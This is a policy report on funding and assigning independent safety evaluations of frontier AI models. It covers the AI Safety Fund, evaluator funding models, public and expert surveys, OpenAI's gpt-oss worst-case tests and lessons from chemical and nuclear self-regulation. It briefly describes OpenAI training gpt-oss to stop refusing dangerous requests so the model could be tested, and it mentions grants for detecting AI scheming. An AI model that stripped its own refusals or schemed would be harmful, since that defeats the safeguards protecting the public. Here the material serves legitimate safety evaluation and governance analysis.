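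The next round invited applications on biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. The AI Safety Fund's *RFP* (2024), the call for cybersecurity proposals, shows how a funder can steer research without dictating its conclusions. It offered $350,000 to $600,000 for projects of up to a year and suggested topics such as whether models can exploit unknown security holes, how much they help human attackers, and how well they carry out phishing. Applicants could also propose other technical cybersecurity research, and the fund promised that criticism of the funders would not rule out a proposal. But a study of whether OpenAI or Google had followed its own safety policy would have been hard to fit within the call.

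In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over management of the AI Safety Fund. The fund's staff presented the Forum's "close connection to leading frontier AI developers" as an advantage. Such a connection can help researchers choose useful questions and get answers from companies. But the Forum's members were the companies that the fund's researchers studied, which made the promise of independence harder to believe than when Meridian was in charge.

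The Frontier Model Forum announced 11 grants from the second round on 11 December 2025, nearly 11 months after the deadline for cybersecurity proposals. According to its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the recipients were chosen from over 100 proposals and shared more than $5 million, an average of about $450,000 each. Four were universities. The others included Apollo Research, for software that detects scheming without looking inside the model, and SecureBio, for tests of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Less than a year later, Apollo was assessing OpenAI's models from inside the company and SecureBio was working with Anthropic. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paid into the fund. Because the grants went through an intermediary, they created a weaker tie than a direct contract would.

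The fund produced some practical tools. SecureBio built a test of 322 questions, with original photographs and microscope images, about problems that arise in virus laboratories. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Nemesys Insights, a research company, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial weapons. As of June 2025, these still had to be checked for dangerous information before publication. Developers can use tests like these to see whether a model has reached a threshold in their safety policies. The tests are also a clear example of the public good in the economists' argument, since one team's work can serve every developer.

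Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* describes a laboratory study that the Forum was funding with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. Novices would attempt a multi-step biological procedure using either an AI model or only the internet. An independent board of biosafety and security experts would review the results and decide whether and when to publish them. This gives outsiders rather than the companies control over publication, which is better than what METR got from OpenAI in 2026.

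No available evidence shows that any of this work changed a decision to release a model. The entire fund was also modest, about as large as the $10 million that IBM spent on one small model, Granite 3. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* says the remaining money will support narrow projects on urgent problems and mentions no further open competition.

### Ways to pay an evaluator

An evaluator's independence depends on who pays and also on who picks the evaluator. The usual arrangements differ on both.

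| Source of money | Example | Who picks the evaluator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Donations | METR | The company usually has to agree |
| Pooled industry levy | A 2025 proposal | The fund |
| Government | The UK's AI Security Institute | The government |
| Direct fees | FAR.AI, Accenture | Usually the company being tested |

METR, which has one of the strictest funding policies, relies on donations and has taken no money from AI companies. METR's *Why donate?* says it can't accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. A small part of its income comes from a contract to provide technical help to the European AI Office.

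METR accepts a lot of free use of companies' models. Some of this is unavoidable, since testing a model requires running it, and paying for every query would use up too much of an evaluator's budget. But METR also uses the free access for its own research and engineering, so the companies it assesses give it something valuable that they could take away.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies. Its founder, Miles Brundage, used to lead policy research at OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI refuses cash from frontier companies and their executives but accepts usage credits from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. In a 2026 pilot, AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models without payment. The participants published the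 method that August, but AVERI gave its findings only to Google.

Unlike METR, AVERI takes gifts from current employees of AI companies, provided they aren't executives. Many of these employees own shares, so they may lose money if an audit delays a product. Brundage sees them as people who know what goes on inside the companies and want more accountability. He adds in *The Launch of AVERI* that no donor provides a majority of the institute's funding.

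AVERI's donors include the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer that writes standards for AI. Brundage told Fortune that the company sees audits as a way to check whether its standards are met. This may be a good reason to give, but the company has a product to sell, so philanthropic money is not always free of commercial interests.

AVERI's budget also shows how expensive this work is. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026) reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff over two years. That is about $460,000 per person per year, including non-salary costs. Auditors need rare skills, and the companies they would audit can offer them high salaries.

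Koivula and Tlaie call philanthropy "unpredictable and insufficient" and want companies to pay for evaluations through a common fund. Each would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate any who work with a single company. An independent non-profit would manage it, with advice from industry and civil society.

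A levy like this would raise far more than the AI Safety Fund did, and a company couldn't punish a critical evaluator by ending its contract. But if the levy is based on capital spending, a developer that rents its computing power from a cloud company might owe very little, even if its models were among the most capable. Companies could also leave a voluntary fund after a bad result. Koivula and Tlaie cited Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independence, but Meridian had already announced its closure when they published their proposal.

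Governments can fund research by requiring companies to pay or by using public money. Britain's AI Security Institute runs a grant programme for alignment research with £27 million from public, private and philanthropic sources. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million, about a fifth. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed in the first round, and 60 received grants. The institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that it has also given 20 grants of up to £200,000 for research on protecting infrastructure and other social systems. Public funding doesn't depend on a model's sales, but ministers set its priorities, and these may include attracting AI companies.

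FAR.AI takes the simpler approach of charging clients directly. It explains in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services so that charitable money doesn't subsidise private companies. It gives discounts to non-profits and public bodies, and has safeguards to protect its independence. Charging fees still gives FAR.AI a financial tie to its clients, which METR avoids by letting donors cover costs that a company could pay.

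Fees may become more common. An Illinois law enacted in July 2026 will require large developers to commission independent audits starting in 2028. Brundage has suggested that companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. This would preserve the main benefit of a levy without requiring a permanent fund, but someone else would have to choose the auditor.

### One donor's share of Epoch AI's funding

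Critics often say that a few donors support the whole field. Epoch AI, a research non-profit that tracks AI progress and tests models, publishes enough information for readers to check how far it depends on a few donors itself. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more from June 2022 to October 2026.

| Donor | Listed donations | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $47.85 million | 95.6% |
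| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $0.65 million | 1.3% |
| Jaan Tallinn | $0.60 million | 1.2% |
| Likith Govindaiah | $0.40 million | 0.8% |
| Four others | $0.57 million | 1.1% |

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave $22.7 million in October 2026 alone. Without that month's donations, it would still dominate, with a share of about 93%.

The calculation leaves out small gifts, a grant of undisclosed size from Schmidt Sciences, and income from contracts with companies and governments. Epoch AI says most of its funding comes from grants and donations. Even if contracts had brought in as much as all the listed donations, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied about 48% of the total. If Coefficient Giving stopped donating, Epoch AI would therefore have to shrink or find a great deal of money elsewhere.

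That is strong evidence of dependence but doesn't show that Coefficient Giving influences what Epoch AI publishes. About 93% of the money was general support, which Epoch AI could spend as it saw fit. The rest was for computing power, a tracker of data centres and improvements to a mathematics test. General support gives a donor little control over individual projects, but it can still make an organisation cautious because the staff know who will decide on the next grant.

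Epoch AI receives donations but also has ties to AI companies. It worked with OpenAI on the mathematics test and has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it seeks full editorial independence over anything it publishes and commits to disclosing such arrangements. It also invests some of its reserves in AI and semiconductor shares, so its finances improve a little when the industry does well.

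One organisation can't represent the whole field. AVERI has no majority donor, and METR names more than a dozen sources of support, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Sijbrandij Foundation and the AI Security Institute. METR's list omits amounts, so nobody could use it to repeat the calculation.

### Shared donors and donors' views

Several organisations share the same funders. Coefficient Giving supports Epoch AI, FAR.AI and AVERI. Schmidt Sciences has funded Epoch AI, FAR.AI, METR and the AI Safety Fund. If a few donors moved on to another cause, many organisations would lose funding at once. The organisations could also all neglect the same problem, because people who apply to the same funders learn what those funders like.

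Donors' priorities have probably influenced what release practices cover. Donors worried about catastrophes have funded tests for risks from biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most developers' safety policies cover the first two, while discrimination and image abuse get less space in the policies. Donors may not have caused this difference, since companies and governments had their own reasons to worry about weapons, but developers can more easily include a threshold in a policy when someone has already funded the test.

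Some critics object to donors' politics. The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news organisation, described the ten foundations in the 2023 pledge as "largely liberal" and portrayed them as promoting the Biden administration's agenda. Its article also linked two of them, Omidyar Network and Democracy Fund, to the same billionaire, Pierre Omidyar. The article's wider claims about censorship are partisan, but the foundations did adopt a list of priorities from the vice president. They could have avoided this suspicion by choosing a similar list themselves.

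In the donors' defence, they don't all want the same things. Humanity AI's members fund work on jobs, schools and democracy, which donors focused on catastrophic risks mostly don't. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, argued that the stakes were too high to leave decisions to a few companies and their leaders, according to the Associated Press' *Foundations want to curb AI developers' influence*. He has a point, because without donors the companies would choose most of the research questions. But foundations are also unelected, and they don't lose customers or votes when they ignore criticism.

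### Fortunes from AI companies

Two of the AI Safety Fund's four philanthropic partners had links to companies that also paid into it. Jaan Tallinn, who also gave to Epoch AI, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. These links do not show that their gifts came with conditions.

The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, has a much closer connection, since it controls OpenAI and received a stake of about 26% when the company restructured in October 2025. If it paid for research that led OpenAI to delay a profitable model, it could reduce its own wealth. An evaluator that took its money would have nearly the same conflict of interest as one that OpenAI paid directly. But unlike an ordinary donor, the Foundation could get OpenAI to adopt a better release practice instead of paying someone to recommend one.

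Company founders may soon give away large sums. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. METR's rule would exclude direct gifts from them, and AVERI's would exclude gifts from executives. An independent fund could take founders' money and make grants to evaluators, provided the founders had no say in those grants. If the fund received Anthropic shares, it would need to sell them, because it would otherwise still benefit from Anthropic's success.

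### Small grants beside large companies

Philanthropic grants are small compared with what companies spend. Humanity AI's $500 million over five years is half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in evaluation capacity over the same length of time, and only a little of Humanity AI's money will go to testing or release. Some donors give much less. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* reports just over $1 million in six months for projects on the risks of advanced AI.

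Grants smaller than company budgets can still be useful, because testing a model usually costs much less than training it and a good method can serve many companies for years. Donors get the most for their money when they fund work that others can copy. METR's idea for frontier safety policies spread to at least twelve developers without METR having to build a model.

Philanthropic funding helps less when the obstacle is access. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to a narrower assessment than METR had proposed. METR had recently announced about $71 million in commitments, so a shortage of money is unlikely to have been the reason for the narrower scope.

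## Which group suits which task

No group combines expertise, access, independence and money, so it makes sense to assign the work task by task. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* (Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, 2025) suggests how to decide who should develop evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards work.

### Choosing who develops a test

Thurnherr and colleagues compare four approaches. The government institutes in the table are bodies like Britain's AI Security Institute.

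| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A government institute | Independence, security, access to classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up other evaluators |
| A government institute with hired experts | Specialist knowledge, easier oversight, access to classified information | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| An outside organisation with a grant | Room for experiments, more evaluators who can repeat each other's work | Harder to oversee, less accountable to the public |
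| The AI company | Expertise, low cost | Conflict of interest, harder to oversee |

Thurnherr and colleagues choose between these approaches using criteria about the risk and about the method of testing. They mention nine criteria in the abstract but list eight in the text.

- *Knowledge of the risk.* Some tests need rare expertise, for example in virology. This favours whoever employs the specialists, though a government can build up its own team over time.
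- *Secrecy.* If the work needs classified information, a government usually has to do it. But much of the work on biological risk doesn't, because a test can measure how well a model solves ordinary laboratory problems.
- *Urgency.* If serious harm could come soon and no good test exists, the fastest group should develop one.
- *Incentives.* The worse the possible harm, the more the people who write the test need to want to prevent it. If companies and outside evaluators both have other interests, the government should do more.
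- *Access to the model.* Outsiders can write a general test without seeing any particular model. Other tests have to fit one model closely, which favours its developer unless it lets outsiders in. Tests of open-weight models need especially deep access, because attackers will have it too.
- *Cost.* The group must be able to pay for experts, data and computing power.
- *Knowledge of the method.* Drawing out everything a model can do takes technical skill, much of which is in the private sector.
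- *Ease of checking.* If a government can easily verify that a test works, it can more safely leave the development to others, even to a company with a conflict of interest.

The government, or whoever is assigning the work, first rules out groups that lack the necessary knowledge, clearance, access or money. It then considers which of the remaining groups would be fastest, which are independent enough given the severity of the risk, and whether a public body would notice if a self-interested group produced a bad test.

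Two of the worked examples concern biological weapons, but Thurnherr and colleagues would assign them to different groups. They would have a government institute develop the first, which would test whether a model can give detailed instructions for advanced weapons. The testers would need deep access to the model and perhaps classified information. The second would compare how well people do a relevant task with and without a model's help, using only unclassified information. The researchers would fund several outside organisations to develop this kind of test, and perhaps also require companies to develop tests that others can verify.

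The criteria can conflict, and Thurnherr and colleagues don't say how to weigh them. When a test is urgent, the fastest group may well be the company with the most to lose from a bad result. They acknowledge that the framework isn't detailed enough for every decision. They also assume that developing a study with human participants would be fairly cheap. Designing one may be, but Anthropic's experience suggests that running one can take a long time and still give an ambiguous result.

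The 15 co-authors include employees of Apollo Research, SecureBio and the British institute, which could all get work under these recommendations. Foundations appear only as funders, and civil society has no distinct role, which is reasonable for writing test questions about viruses. But somebody also has to choose which harms to test for, which Thurnherr and colleagues count as part of development. The people at risk have a much stronger claim to take part in that choice than in writing the questions.

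### How other industries divide the work

Part of the framework comes from *Public vs Private Bodies*, an earlier study of audits outside AI by Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024). They started with sectors that governments classify as critical infrastructure, kept those with many new patents, and chose a typical product or security system within each. The nine resulting regimes cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, company accounts, financial securities, large online platforms, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors. All are American except the one for online platforms, which is European.

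For each regime, Stein and colleagues recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it. They also scored each industry using rough proxies, such as the length of its technical standards as a sign of how uncertain the risks are. Public bodies generally did more where accidents could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were uncertain, checking was costly and the information was sensitive, a combination Stein and colleagues call "criticality". In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at every stage. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence while the government oversees the auditors.

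Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for assigning an audit:

1. *Criticality.* If it is high, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do the work.
2. *Efficiency.* If it is low, ask who already has the staff, skills and access, or could acquire them most easily. Private firms suit work that involves many audits and little sensitive information.
3. *Suitable auditors.* Choose the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers.

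For AI, they recommend that public bodies take a direct part in critical-risk tests that need access to a model's inner workings. Private evaluators under public supervision could run standard tests through ordinary queries and audit how a company manages its risks and security.

Stein and colleagues estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the US or the EU might need hundreds of public employees for this work. They scaled the number of staff who audit other US industries to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024. The three industries they ranked as most similar to a high-risk AI industry give very different estimates: 1,250 to 2,000 people based on nuclear cybersecurity, 600 to 900 based on aviation, and 100 to 200 based on medical devices. The estimate also doubles if AI revenue doubles, even if the number of models that need testing stays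 the same. Stein and colleagues call their figures initial, rough approximations.

More seriously, the study describes how governments divide audit work but doesn't show whether that division prevents accidents. Stein and colleagues assume that an audit regime works well when the auditor's strengths fit the industry's conditions. Their nine cases are good evidence that governments tend to keep the most dangerous and secretive audits for themselves, but only weak evidence that they are right to do so. The study also doesn't treat academics or civil society groups as separate types of auditor, so it doesn't show which audits would suit them.

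### What experts and the public prefer

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023) reports an April and May 2023 survey that asked experts to rate 50 practices for companies trying to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 replied. Among those who replied, 98% agreed that companies should commission outside audits of their models, and 98% supported red teaming, in which testers deliberately look for ways to make a model do harm.

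Company experts agreed with the 50 statements more strongly on average than academics or people from civil society did. But support was weaker for more specific statements about release or about who should do the checking. The statement against unsafe open releases drew 13.7% disagreement, among the five highest. On a scale from −2 to 2, company experts rated the idea of AI companies scrutinising each other 1.2 on average, compared with 0.3 for academics and 0.2 for civil society. The academic and civil society groups had only 13 members each and the differences weren't statistically significant, so this is at most a hint that outsiders don't regard a rival company as an independent check.

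Schuett and colleagues chose people with a record in AI safety and governance, and thought they had probably favoured experts they already knew. They also suspected that the abstract wording increased agreement. Someone can support "third-party audits" without accepting any particular auditor, budget or deadline.

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) surveyed a broader group of 76 experts, including specialists in infrastructure, democracy, weapons and discrimination. They rated 27 measures against four types of large-scale risk. Depending on the risk, 62–87% agreed that outside audits before release would be effective, and 63–83% said the same of having outsiders assess how a company tests for dangerous capabilities. Only 7.9% of the experts worked in industry. The paper also lists as a limitation its assumption that each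 measure would be legally required, done well and overseen by a competent regulator, so the high ratings don't show that a voluntary audit on a company's terms would work.

The public also wants outside testing but is divided about who should write the rules. In a Gallup poll of Americans, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety before release. Asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the US government and 53% chose companies working together, so some evidently chose both. Only 16% would let each company write its own.

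Independent experts also came first when the policy group Fathom asked whom Americans trust to govern AI. Fathom (2025) found that 56% trusted independent experts, 50% trusted technology companies and 35% trusted the federal government. In Fathom's *AI Governance*, the figures are 71% for independent experts, 61% for technology companies and 51% for federal agencies. The order is the same in both polls, but trust in every group is at least 11 points higher in *AI Governance*. Differences in the questions or sample may explain part of the gap.

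Although trust in the government is low, nearly two-thirds of Americans think it has done too little to regulate AI, including majorities of both Democrats and Republicans (Weingarten, 2026, *Most Americans say government regulates AI 'too little,' survey shows*). Trust also depends partly on who is in power. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, based on a February 2026 survey, reports that Democrats are now more doubtful than Republicans about the government's ability to regulate AI, a reversal of the earlier pattern.

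These surveys are good evidence about legitimacy. If only 16% of Americans would let each company make its own rules, a release practice that a company writes and checks alone will have trouble winning public confidence. But the surveys are poor evidence about competence, because most respondents have no way of knowing who can retrain a model to look for hidden capabilities. "Independent experts" could also mean METR, a university or Accenture, which differ greatly in funding and skills. And respondents can only choose from the answers they are given. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* offered 2,000 American adults six ways of overseeing powerful AI, from the US government to no oversight, and none of them was a university, a charity or an advocacy group.

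### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, it tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) designed the tests with others at OpenAI and describe them in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

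1. They imagined an attacker with technical skill, good data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.
2. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero.
3. They trained one version further on biology, with a web browser and expert data, and another on hacking exercises.
4. They compared the results with o3, OpenAI's own hosted model, and with open-weight models from other developers.

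The biology version beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's internal biology tests and did worse on the others. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which, under its safety policy, a model counts as a significant help to people seeking known biological weapons. Among open models, the biology version was generally the most capable, but often only by a little. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological capability already available.

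SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit, ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained models scored about 3–5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open model available for comparison. After SecureBio had finished, two newer open models came out, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI tested these itself and found them competitive with its retrained version of gpt-oss. As with GPT-2, the baseline for marginal risk rose while OpenAI was preparing the release, and this time no outsider ran the final comparison. However, OpenAI hadn't given the rival models any extra training, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become, which would make gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

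### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) names METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang as outside reviewers of the testing method. They received an early draft of the research paper, details of the training data and results from a trial on another model, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

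The table shows some of the urgent recommendations. ProtocolQA is a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory instructions.

| Recommendation | OpenAI's response |
| --- | --- |
| Check that the ProtocolQA results are reliable | Adopted; OpenAI also added a similar test based on unpublished material |
| Train the biology version on data more like ProtocolQA | Adopted |
| Distinguish a refusal from an inability to answer | Adopted |
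| Publish clear criteria for rating a model "High" | Partly adopted, according to METR |
| Let the model make several attempts in every test and keep the best | Declined; OpenAI expected little gain |
| Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is "High" | Declined; OpenAI thought that dropping it would leave a major gap |
| Estimate how far open models could fill in where closed models refuse | Declined; OpenAI expected to learn little |

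The review improved the tests, but OpenAI limited what the reviewers could suggest. METR (2025) explains that a recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk, improve the tests or add new ones, and be feasible within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

The biggest weakness is that OpenAI didn't publish its criteria for "High". METR paid special attention to ProtocolQA because o3 had beaten the expert benchmark on the other three biology tests in the comparison. One test could therefore have determined whether OpenAI rated a model "High". OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't disclose them. The reviewers could improve the measurements, but they didn't know what result would have counted against the release.

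OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss had not reached "High" in biology or cybersecurity, even after the extra training. The company then published the weights without giving the outside reviewers a vote.

Anyone could download and test gpt-oss after its release. But OpenAI sensibly kept the retrained versions private and gave few details of how it made them, so repeating the worst-case tests would take a lot of money and skill. METR checked whether OpenAI had followed its 17 recommendations and published its findings 11 weeks after the release. METR says OpenAI counted nine as adopted, but METR's own table lists eight. They probably disagree about the criteria for "High", which METR counted as only partly addressed. OpenAI approved METR's post before publication and had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and final papers, though METR says its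 conclusions didn't change.

This kind of review doesn't seem to have become routine for open-weight models. The reviews and tests METR announced between then and early November 2026 mostly concern Anthropic's and OpenAI's hosted models and internal systems.

By the criteria of Thurnherr and colleagues, OpenAI was a good choice to retrain the model, because it had the skills, equipment and full access, but a poor choice to be the only one who knew the pass mark. The severity of the risk and the depth of access also favour involving a government institute, but OpenAI named none among the reviewers. METR suggests that companies share exact thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before running the tests. This modest improvement would have required little from OpenAI and left the final decision with the company.

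### If a university group wanted to publish a biology model

Suppose six university researchers have trained a model that designs proteins. It could speed up work on vaccines, but it might also help someone make a toxin more dangerous. The researchers want to publish the weights so that laboratories everywhere can use them. The table lists the six leadership jobs in the gpt-oss release, with a suggested assignment for each in this hypothetical case.

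| Job | OpenAI's gpt-oss | The university's model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposing a practice | OpenAI | Biologists and outside evaluators |
| Testing | Mainly OpenAI, with SecureBio and advice from reviewers | A government institute or specialist evaluator, helped by the researchers |
| Deciding on the release | OpenAI | The university, after an outside opinion |
| Checking compliance | METR, for its own recommendations | The research funder |
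| Paying | OpenAI and METR's donors | A public funder or philanthropy |
| Convening | OpenAI | The funder or a scientific society |

*Proposing* falls to a different group for protein models because OpenAI's method doesn't transfer easily to them. ProtocolQA is a set of questions in English for a model to answer, whereas a protein model produces designs. Biologists would have to work out which designs are worrying and how to recognise them without making anything dangerous.

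*Testing* changes the most. The researchers may know more biology than most AI companies do, but they probably have no experience of thinking like an attacker and no million-dollar budget for worst-case training. Unlike a company, they plan to give the weights away, so they have no commercial reason to hide them from a tester. An evaluator could study the entire model for weeks instead of relying on a draft paper and an hour of questions. If the test needs classified knowledge of toxins, a government institute should run it. Otherwise, a specialist organisation such as SecureBio could.

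This arrangement would become slow if hundreds of university groups wanted to publish biology models. Under Stein and colleagues' efficiency step, approved private or academic evaluators could screen models quickly, and a government institute would examine only those that raise concern. A deadline for the institute's answer would prevent indefinite delays for harmless models.

*Deciding* whether to release a model should move from the research team to the university. OpenAI had an internal group to review the evidence, but a professor with a small team may have nobody to challenge their judgment, and has an interest in publishing. The unilateralist's curse is also stronger if dozens of teams can build similar models. A university committee might know little about AI misuse, so it would need the evaluator's opinion before deciding. It should also hear what researchers elsewhere would lose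 if it withheld the model.

*Checking compliance* suits the funder because the funder has power over the researchers before the release. It could make part of the grant conditional on a completed test and ask for proof before anyone uploads the weights. METR's follow-up on gpt-oss, by contrast, came after publication, so it could influence only future releases.

Philanthropies could help most by paying for tests. The university group would welcome a test but can't afford one, whereas a donor's money couldn't have made OpenAI disclose its thresholds. Other teams could also reuse a good method for testing protein models. A donor that is also paying for the model shouldn't choose the evaluator, since it might be reluctant to see its own project fail.

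*Convening* should include people who aren't hoping to use the model. OpenAI says it developed gpt-oss with feedback from the open-source community, its likely users. A funder could also invite public health officials, biosecurity specialists and patients' groups. They could discuss how much added risk a faster vaccine is worth without seeing the dangerous details, and could settle general rules before a particular team is waiting for an answer.

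Most of this would be unnecessary if the six researchers had built a model that predicts which wheat varieties survive drought. The possible harm is small and easy to understand, so criticality is low. They could test and document the model themselves, ask a colleague to check the work, and publish the weights the same week.

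## What makes agreed practices hold

Giving each job to the right group achieves little if developers can ignore the result. A company may agree to a practice but never adopt it, or adopt it and then drop it when it becomes a disadvantage. Twenty companies signed the Seoul commitments to publish a safety policy, but by December 2025 only twelve had a detailed one. Two months later Anthropic, one of the twelve, dropped its pledge to pause because it expected rivals to carry on.

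A company is more likely to keep to a practice if it loses something by breaking it.

| Means | What a company or researcher can lose | Example from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Peer pressure | The respect of others in the field | Connor Leahy kept his copy of GPT-2 private after talking to OpenAI and others |
| Publicity | Reputation | The Foundation Model Transparency Index |
| Exclusion | A place in a group or market | NeurIPS required a statement on broader impact from anyone who wanted to publish there |
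| Insurance and purchasing terms | Cover or customers | Business customers ask IBM how it built a model |
| Law | Money, or permission to operate | The EU's AI Act |

Peer pressure and publicity are easy to apply, but they work only on people who care what others think. Exclusion works only if membership is valuable. Researchers need to publish at conferences like NeurIPS, but a developer could leave the Frontier Model Forum and keep selling its models. Insurers and customers can reward careful companies without a new law if they can tell which companies are careful. Laws can bind unwilling companies, but legislators are slow to change them.

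Other industries have relied on these means for decades, and their results are a useful guide to what might work for AI.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful ones suffered for the accidents of others. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care. Nash, who has studied trade association codes, finds that associations impose them only in industries that the public considers unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

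Every member of the association had to take part in the programme, whose six codes contained over 100 management practices. Each company set its own targets, though, so it could in principle have met the requirement to reduce waste by using less office paper. Companies also graded their own progress each year. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so.

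*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme worked, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Participation grew from 130 companies in 1990 to 160 in 1996.

1. King and Lenox took each plant's reports of toxic releases, which US law requires, and weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
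2. They estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally release in a given year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that amount.
3. They combined the plants' scores into a score for each company.
4. They compared how quickly members and non-members improved, allowing for differences such as size, public visibility and earlier pollution.

Members of Responsible Care were larger and better known than non-members, and polluted more for their size and type of business. After 1990 they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, partly because few companies joined or left during the period. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care didn't speed up its members' progress on toxic releases, but weak evidence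 that it slowed them. It didn't measure progress on the programme's other aims, such as preparing for emergencies.

The whole industry's toxic releases, weighted by danger, fell by nearly half over the period. A member could therefore have truthfully reported great progress since joining, even though non-members did at least as well. Evaluating AI companies' commitments also requires comparing members' improvement with non-members'. Members of the Frontier Model Forum scored much higher than other companies on the 2023 White House commitments, but nobody measured how much either group had improved.

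King and Lenox think that companies could use membership as a "smoke screen". If outsiders can't tell members apart, membership protects a poor performer's reputation as much as a good one's, so the poor performer has less reason to improve. Many AI safety policies share the weaknesses that made this possible, since each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. AI is also harder to check. King and Lenox could compare companies because the government required plants to report their releases every year, but there is no equivalent reporting for most of the AI risks that worry people. An annual average would also be little help in judging the risk of a rare catastrophe.

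The programme later became stricter. In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to the research by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. Chemical Processing, a trade magazine, later described the programme's mandatory compliance and auditing as "remarkable". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that a federal report credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in improving the programme. Academics may have helped to strengthen the programme by measuring its failure, though this took more than a decade from its launch.

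### Why nuclear operators listened to INPO

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran US nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that same year. Wallace (2011), a former nuclear executive, lists its main programmes in *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* as evaluations, training, analysis and assistance. Wallace also notes that companies cancelled 100 planned plants after the accident and that no new plant received a licence for 32 years. The accident wasn't the only cause, but it showed every operator how much another company's mistake could damage its own business.

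INPO sends experienced people to inspect plants. At a closed session of its annual conference, it also shows the heads of the operating companies a ranking of the plants from best to worst, according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*. The chief executive whose plant ranks last has to face the other executives, whose businesses that plant endangers.

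But INPO has always relied on financial pressure as well as embarrassment. Under the US Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators share the cost of compensating victims of a major accident. INPO membership is officially voluntary, but Jack Devanney, a blogger who rates INPO's inspectors far above the government's, argues that the act made the plants each other's insurers and that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance.

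INPO also had a regulator behind it. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects plants and can fine their operators. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice shown the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. INPO rarely needed to do this, because operators knew INPO could go to the NRC if they ignored its advice.

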